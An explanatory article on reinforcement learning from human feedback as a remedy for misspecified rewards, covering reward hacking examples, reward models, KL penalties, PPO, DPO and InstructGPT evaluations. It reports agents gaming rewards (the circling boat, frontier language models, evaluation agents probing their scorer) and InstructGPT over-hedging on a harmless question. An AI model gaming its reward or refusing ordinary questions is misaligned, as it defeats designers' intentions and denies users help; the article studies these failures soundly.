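# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a remedy for misspecified rewards and an aid to human supervisors

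## What is reward misspecification, and why use human feedback against it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments. People compare or rate a system's outputs, a separate model learns to predict what they would prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Researchers proposed the method for goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula, and AI companies have since made it a standard part of training chatbots. It addresses reward misspecification, a problem that is older than chatbots and can occur wherever a system learns from a reward.

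Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system receives an input, such as a camera image or a user's question, and produces an output, such as a steering command or an answer. The *policy* is the system seen as a rule: for a given input x it gives each possible output y a probability, π(y | x). After each output a program returns a number, the *reward*, r(x, y). The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with higher rewards become more probable, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The aim is the policy with the largest average reward:

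maximise E[r(x, y)] over π, with y drawn from π(· | x)

Researchers call this search *optimisation*. In a task with many steps, such as a game, the goal is to maximise the sum of the rewards along the way.

Apart from the choice of training tasks, the reward is the only way designers specify what they want in this loop. Atari games have a score and board games have a winner, but most work has neither. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty partly to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. Even where a true measure exists, it can be too sparse to learn from. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, a beginner that always fails gets no signal about how to improve. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts usually replace the sparse measure with a denser one, which gives rewards more often,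 and design it by ad hoc trial and error.

### The boat race

The standard example of a misspecified reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). OpenAI's researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which the aim, as most people understand it, is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than any boat could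 score by completing the course in the normal way.

The mismatch between the score and the race is *reward misspecification*, which means that the reward used in training differs from what the designers want. The circling is *reward hacking*, which means that the policy gains a high reward in a way that fails the designers' intention. The mismatch existed as soon as the researchers chose the score, but a less capable agent might never have exposed it.

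DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, treats the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, a bonus on the way to a goal that makes learning easier. Such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus gives each position s a value Φ(s), like an altitude, and a move from s to s′ earns the difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A loop that returns to its start earns zero (leaving aside any discount on later rewards), so circling would have earned nothing. But this fix requires the designer to already know what went wrong, and it still needs a correct reward for finishing.

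### Wrong rewards and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem systematically in four simulated environments: highway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they defined a "true" reward, representing what the designers want, and one or more wrong rewards, for a total of nine wrong rewards. They trained agents on the wrong rewards and graded them on the true one.

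They sorted the errors into three kinds. *Misweighting* keeps the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. *Ontological* misspecification captures the same idea with a different quantity, for instance average speed instead of average commute time as a gauge of congestion. *Scope* misspecification measures too small an area, as a city would if it monitored speeds only on highways and so pushed the jams into local streets. Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment, with these results:

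| Environment | Kind of error | The wrong reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed near the merge only | Yes | Yes |
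| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ontological | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In five cases, the larger networks did better on the written reward and worse on the intended one. In four of those, the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour. The clearest example is a self-driving car joining a highway under a reward for average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks past a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Average speed went up because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to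 slow down. But average commute time also went up, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

Agents can be made more capable by training them longer or giving them finer control or better data, as well as by making them larger. In Riverraid, the reward that gives too little weight to smooth movement looks harmless in the table, but with longer training the true reward first rose with the written one and then fell. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and better infection data lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation.

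Checking that a reward correlates with the true one would not have caught most of the bad rewards that Pan and colleagues studied. The correlation they measured was negative only in the case of the stopped car, and reward hacking happened elsewhere despite strong positive correlations. The correlation was also weaker in trained agents than in the same agents early in training, as expected if optimisation steers a policy towards situations where the two rewards differ. Monitoring the agents' behaviour was unreliable too. Pan and colleagues tried three simple detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

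Whether a policy counts as misaligned can depend on which reward the researchers chose as the true one. This is so in the insulin example, though not in the example of the car on the ramp. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as worse only because the true reward is the expected cost to a patient short of money, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. A richer patient might well prefer the supposedly misaligned policy.

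Four of the nine wrong rewards did no harm as the networks grew, so a flaw in a reward does not always matter. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) allows for this by defining a reward as misspecified only when the policy the agent derives from it fails the user's expectations. By that definition, the same reward formula for average speed was acceptable for a small network and misspecified for a large one.

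These were small networks in simulators, but the problem persists in far larger models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges reward hacking in current frontier language models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that agents in one evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that scored them worked.

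### When the reward is right and the policy still goes wrong

A policy can also fail when the reward is exactly what its designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned the easier of the two. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

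Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a starker case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its observations included the accumulating negative reward. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for failures like this, in which the agent still acts competently. When they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck, they counted that as a loss of capability.

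Bad behaviour scores well when the reward is wrong, and badly when the agent has wrongly generalised a correct reward. The circling boat scored more than a boat that finished the race, while the CoinRun agent scored badly when it ran past its coin. The remedies also differ. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun error by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, without changing the reward, whereas more training on the same score could only have made the boat better at circling. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both problems at once.

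RLHF is a remedy for misspecified rewards, but it does not guarantee that a policy will learn the intended goal from a correct reward. Shah and colleagues include among their examples InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. Its intended goal was to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but they describe it as informative even when that did harm.

### Recognising good work instead of specifying it

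Clark and Amodei had already listed human feedback as a possible remedy for the boat's behavior, and OpenAI's post suggests that a very small amount of it might have prevented the circling. Feedback could help here because anyone who watches the burning boat circle a lagoon for a few seconds can tell that it is not racing, even without a formula for racing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled earlier work on learning from human ratings to modern neural networks. It gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to express as a formula. A reward for either has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly fits is liable to reward the wrong behavior, as the boat's score did. People could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can perform it, which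 is difficult with a robot that has many joints and a very inhuman shape. Judging the result is easier, but it still takes time, and nobody can watch the thousands of hours of experience that such training needs. The judgments are therefore used to train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, and the model's score serves as the reward.

The approach appeals to Leike and colleagues because they assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things that they could not do themselves. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks. When the answer is only a yes or no, checking it can be as hard as working it out, though they expect evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation.

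Whether a learned reward is any better than a written one depends on two conditions: the reward model must capture the judgments, and the judgments must be right. Write u for how good an output really is by the designers' lights, h for how good the supervisors (the people whose judgments train the model) take it to be, and r̂ for the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

r̂ − u = (r̂ − h) + (h − u)

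The term r̂ − h is the reward model's error about the supervisors, and h − u is the supervisors' error about the output.

Capturing the judgments is a problem of estimation from limited data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents an imperfect reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the output's true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let a sound answer have q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, and a weak but showy one q = 0.4 and s = 1. At α = 0.7 the sound answer wins, 0.69 to 0.58. At α = 0.5 the showy one wins, 0.70 to 0.55, and optimisation then pushes the policy towards showy answers. DeepMind (2017) met the problem in its early experiments with Christiano's method: when people stopped giving feedback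 early in training, the agent could game the learned reward.

The feature s may be an accident of the sample, in which case more comparisons should help, or it may reflect what supervisors like. If they do prefer showy answers, more comparisons only teach the reward model that preference more exactly. Sometimes the solution is to change what the supervisors see. In one task from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, evaluators had trouble judging depth on video, so the researchers added thick white lines as a guide. More comparisons would not have solved this problem, because evaluators watching the original video would have kept misjudging depth.

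## How does RLHF turn human judgments into a reward?

The version of RLHF behind chatbots took shape at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure to instructions of all kinds to produce InstructGPT. Both teams started with a model that could already do the task passably and trained it using people's comparisons of outputs. They could then ask raters to compare the new model's outputs and repeat the process.

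### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote these demonstrations, and the training set held some 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the *reference policy*, π_ref, the starting point for the rest of the training.

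Stiennon and colleagues point out that when a model is trained only to imitate demonstrations, the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct answer that a model could imitate.

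Developers draw several outputs from the model for each prompt and ask raters to compare them. In the summarisation project, raters saw pairs of summaries, some from the current policy and others from earlier models or the people who wrote the posts. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. Ranking saves effort because a ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36.

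The raters work from written instructions, so the reward also depends on what the developers ask for. Helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict when a user requested something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from a somewhat different standard from the one they used to grade the finished policy.

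### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output, including the many that nobody has compared. To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

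P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. The odds in favour of A are e raised to the power of the gap. If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 90% prefer A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is about 2.20.

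To build the reward model, developers usually take the supervised model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number. The new model reads a prompt x and a complete output y and returns a score, r̂(x, y). Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

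Here y_w is the output that the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is small when the model scores the preferred output well above the other and large when it scores it well below. Suppose the raters split 75 to 25 in favour of A. If the model scores A 1.10 above B, the loss is 0.29 for each rater who chose A and 1.39 for each who chose B, an average of 0.56. With no gap the average is 0.69. With a gap of 2.20 it is 0.65, because the larger gap adds more loss from the raters who chose B than it removes from those who chose A. The average is lowest when the gap is exactly ln 3, or about 1.10, where the model's predicted probabilities match the raters' split. This procedure is logistic regression applied to differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

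Ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily because each output appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They prevented this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together. They also used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

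### The KL penalty

The developers could now simply train the policy to earn the highest average score. But the reward model is only an estimate, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may drift far from its starting point and exploit the estimate's weaknesses. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) over π

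The charge uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y drawn from π

For each output that the new policy produces, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, then averages these logarithms. The result is zero if the policy has not changed and positive otherwise. A smaller λ penalises change less, so it allows stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

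This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Each output's old probability is multiplied by exp(r̂/λ), and dividing by Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, one can rewrite the objective for a given prompt as

λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The term λ log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

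In the earlier example, output A has a reward of ln 3 and output B has a reward of 0. Suppose the reference policy produces each half the time. At λ = 1, A's probability is multiplied by 3 and B's by 1, so after rescaling A has 75% and B has 25%. This policy has an average reward of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.13, which leaves 0.69. Always producing A would give a reward of 1.10 and a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 0.41. Staying at half and half would give a reward of 0.55 and no penalty. At λ = 0.5, the multiplier for A is 3², or 9, and A's probability rises to 90%.

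The starting probabilities matter as much as the rewards:

| | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% | A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 63% | 16% | 1.7% |
| λ = 1 | 75% | 25% | 2.9% |
| λ = 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| λ = 0.25 | 99% | 90% | 45% |

An output that raters clearly prefer can remain rare if the reference policy seldom produced it, and an output with zero probability under that policy stays at zero. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat RLHF as reweighting the reference policy towards outputs with high scores. A good supervised model is useful partly because the outputs raters would like best have to be reasonably likely before RLHF begins.

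### Training, selecting or skipping the reward model

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA model. A vocabulary of that size allows about a billion possible outputs of just two tokens.

Developers therefore approximate the solution by trial and error, most famously with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, which need no human labels (InstructGPT used about 31,000), and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more probable and those in worse-than-expected answers less so. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous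 version, whereas the KL penalty penalises the policy's total distance from the reference policy, however many updates it took to get there. According to Shapira and colleagues, PPO comes close to the exact solution if it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network.

*Best-of-n* selection uses the reward model without training the policy. The reference policy produces n outputs for a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If A and B are equally likely and A scores higher, best-of-2 returns A unless both draws are B, so A appears 75% of the time. With four draws, it appears 94% of the time. A larger n strengthens optimisation, much as a smaller λ does.

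Best-of-n, however, uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap between them. If only 51% of raters preferred A, best-of-2 would still return it 75% of the time, whereas the KL solution at λ = 1 would return it 51% of the time. Best-of-n also has to generate n outputs for every answer. To avoid this extra computation at deployment, developers can fine-tune the policy on the winning outputs, a method that Lambert calls rejection sampling (other researchers use that name for best-of-n).

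*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r̂(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

Two outputs for the same prompt share the same Z(x), which is the part that nobody can compute. It cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. The loss for the reward model therefore becomes a loss for the policy itself:

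loss = −log σ(λ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − λ log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The two-output example gives the same result with this method. At λ = 0.5, a policy that has moved A from 50% to 90% implies a reward gap of 0.5 × (ln 1.8 − ln 0.2) = ln 3, the gap that fits a 75–25 split. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't need to sample outputs during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF.

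Although the two methods are mathematically equivalent, they can differ in practice. During PPO the reward model scores outputs that the changing policy has just produced, while basic DPO trains only on the outputs in its dataset. Lambert recounts that DPO had little visible impact until late 2023, then spread quickly once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller training steps). He thinks reinforcement learning has continued to prevail over simpler methods, though he concedes that its advantage is hard to quantify. DPO learns from the same comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it offers no protection against mistaken judgments.

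### Fresh comparisons

Training changes the policy's outputs, and the reward model has no comparisons for the new ones. The policy can then game the learned reward, as agents did in DeepMind's early experiments after people stopped giving feedback. To address this, developers can sample from the new policy, collect more comparisons, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining on everything collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same loop, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies already trained with PPO.

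Later systems repeat this process more often. Lambert counts five documented RLHF rounds for Meta's Llama 2, and reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training. RLHF is now one stage among several. Developers also use reinforcement learning with *automatic checks*, in which a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with an answer key. Some then train several specialist models and use them as teachers for a single final model.

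### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward. If every score for a prompt rises by 10, the differences between scores stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the KL objective also stays the same, even if the shift varies from prompt to prompt. Developers set the zero point by convention, and for InstructGPT they shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero.

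The reward score's lack of a zero point does no harm while the policy is only choosing among answers to one prompt, but it matters if someone reads the score as a grade. Raters who compare two dangerous pieces of medical advice will still pick one, and their choice doesn't record that both were bad. A score of 2 on one prompt also doesn't necessarily indicate a better answer than a score of 1 on another. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that the Bradley–Terry model can place items on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. In RLHF, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so any link between prompts has to come from the reward model's generalisation. *ResponseRank* (2025) expects score comparisons to be meaningful only between outputs or features linked by similar comparisons in the training data.

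*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) adds that the classical Bradley-Terry theory does not transfer directly to reward modeling. Much of that theory is about estimating a separate strength for each player in contests such as chess. A reward model has to use one network to score all possible prompts and outputs, including outputs that were never compared with others.

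The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people prefer one answer to the other, not how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters notice a spelling mistake and prefer the clean version, the gap is 4.60. If only 60% notice a wrong dose and prefer an otherwise identical answer with the correct dose, the gap is 0.41. Training on these scores would reward correcting the spelling far more than correcting the dose.

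A rater's choice also doesn't show why they made it. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments of chatbot answers. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. They may have done so because it was more up to date, longer, more cautious or more polite, and this single comparison fits each explanation equally well.

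More data helps only if it separates the explanations, for example by including short answers that are right and long ones that are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and miss subtler differences in truthfulness. Chaudhari and colleagues describe reward learning as inference, with the comparisons as evidence. When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the constraints built into the network and its training determine which one the model learns. The model can then learn the spurious feature s from the previous section, which the preference data happened to reward, even when every rater has judged correctly.

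### When raters disagree

The 75–25 split in the worked example could mean that every rater finds the choice close and would pick A three times out of four, or that three-quarters of the raters always want A and the rest always want B. If the developers pool the judgments without recording who made them, both cases give the same proportions, and therefore the same reward gap of 1.10 and the same policy. Producing A more often is reasonable if all the raters find the choice close, but if a quarter of them always want B, those raters get the wrong answer more often.

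Optimisation then magnifies the majority's advantage. At λ = 1, with equal starting probabilities, the policy produces B 25% of the time, matching the minority's share. At λ = 0.5 it does so 10% of the time, and at λ = 0.25 about 1%. Even a 60–40 split becomes 98–2 at λ = 0.1. A policy that almost never produces B may therefore give the false impression that the raters agreed.

Two InstructGPT raters agreed only about 73% of the time, even though OpenAI had screened and trained them. Ouyang and colleagues also split the raters into five groups and trained each reward model on four of the groups. These models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72% of the time and those of the group left out 70% of the time. The reward models thus generalized well to other contractors on the same project, and they predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater could. These results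 don't show whether the models would generalize to the wider public, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its raters and researchers.

How much information pooling loses depends on why annotators disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or real differences in values, and cites evidence from PRISM's 1,500 participants in 75 countries that preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied labels on the border between hateful and merely offensive posts, and suggests that averaging value judgments makes models overconfident where confidence is least justified. It did not test reward models, so it offers this only as a hypothesis for RLHF. With three annotators per post, it also could not distinguish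 a difference in values from a misreading.

Some disagreement comes from people who are inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined a dataset of harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. It repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The verdict reversed on 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The less consistent raters were also more permissive, so their inconsistency did not simply average out. Keeping every dissenting judgment would therefore preserve some noise and bias along with minority values.

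Instead of fitting one reward to everyone, some proposed methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, keep track of groups. According to *Hidden Consensus*, even these methods lose the plurality of acceptable answers if they end by selecting a single one as the target. Before applying any of the formulas, developers have to decide whose judgments to collect and whether to average out disagreements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that developers make these decisions in very different ways, and that their technical reports often justify them only in part or not at all.

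## Where does a learned reward do better than a written one?

Learning a reward from raters' comparisons requires many assumptions about the raters and their choices, so it is worth doing only if it trains better policies than the alternatives. Three projects between 2017 and 2022 gave evidence that it does, first with simulated robots and video games, then with summaries, and then with instructions that customers sent to a language model. Some of their experiments tested the learned reward against something other than a written reward, which affects how much each result proves.

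### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and they typically took three to five seconds to answer. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and training fitted each clip's total reward to people's choices. New clips came from the policy as it trained.

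The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves. It was unclear to them how to write a reward for these behaviours, so they could judge the results only by watching.

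Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only for grading. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also tried artificial labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that the learned reward may have given credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, and so guided the agent earlier.

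Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The learned reward did best on Enduro. An agent trained on the score struggled there because random driving rarely passes another car. People rewarded any progress towards passing one, so the agent trained on their judgments did better, although a different algorithm trained on the score did about as well. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on artificial labels, which contained no human error, never matched those trained on the score.

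When a correct score already exists, a learned reward is usually an imperfect substitute. It can still do better if the score is too sparse to learn from, because people notice partial progress. But people can reward only what they see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large turning forces in the joints from the standard rewards for the robot tasks, because someone watching can't see those forces directly.

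### Why judging can be easier than demonstrating

Judging a backflip is much easier than controlling Hopper's joints through one. Leike and colleagues were counting on this gap between evaluating a behavior and producing it, and it makes the feedback cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25.

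People who compare clips also don't have to invent a scale or remember what a 6 out of 10 meant an hour ago. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores, though on Atari neither had a consistent advantage.

A policy trained with human judgments can also outperform the people who demonstrate the task. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine games. Without using the games' scores, their agents beat an imitation-learning baseline on seven and reached superhuman performance on two.

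### Summaries and ROUGE

ROUGE, a widely used written measure for summarisation, scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary written by a person. A count of shared words cannot distinguish "Anna blames Tom" from "Tom blames Anna". The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' main reward models did much better on this kind of error. When the researchers swapped the participants' roles in a summary, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

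ROUGE looked more reliable than it is for judging single summaries because researchers often used it to compare whole systems. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes that it correlates well with human judgment at that level, where errors on single summaries can average out. But on 2,500 rated summaries of 500 news articles, it could hardly identify the individual summaries that people liked. That makes it a poor reward, because reinforcement learning scores outputs one at a time. A reward learned from the ratings followed human judgments significantly better, and summarisers trained on it produced summaries that people rated more highly.

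Stiennon and colleagues then used each measure for best-of-n selection. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, selected the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models, and had raters judge the selected summaries. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, including an earlier one trained on about three-quarters as much data.

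This is the most direct evidence that a learned reward can do better than a written one, because the summaries came from the same model and only the measure changed. It also shows why a written measure can seem adequate at first. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models. On pairs from a policy trained with RLHF, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time. ROUGE was therefore least useful for the better summaries, where further progress required distinguishing good summaries from very good ones.

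The RLHF policies also did better than supervised models trained to imitate human-written summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. Some of this advantage came from length, since the RLHF policies wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policies, length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training.

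A bigger reservation is that Stiennon and colleagues' result doesn't separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of having more human work to learn from. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and they could not afford to collect demonstrations on the same scale for the supervised model. They argue that comparisons should have the advantage where good demonstrations take great skill or time, but writing a two-line summary of a Reddit post takes little of either.

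### InstructGPT's gains and losses

Open-ended instructions had no established measure like ROUGE to serve as a baseline, so Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model they had started from, which had learned only to predict text. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers lowered that to 71%.

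Those figures compare RLHF with text prediction, not with a written reward. Two other baselines from Ouyang and colleagues are a little closer to that comparison. They trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Public tasks tend to be ones that a program can easily grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Both baselines learned by imitation, so this doesn't test a written reward either, but it suggests that developers who choose tasks because they are easy to score may miss much of what users want.

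Training on raters' preferences did not always make a model more truthful. InstructGPT did invent information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text (21% of the time against 41%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for false answers, the larger InstructGPT models also improved, but the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

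InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

RLHF also made the model worse at some things it could already do. Its scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of decline an "alignment tax". The reward model had learned what raters liked in answers to customers' prompts, so its score did little to preserve skills that those prompts seldom required.

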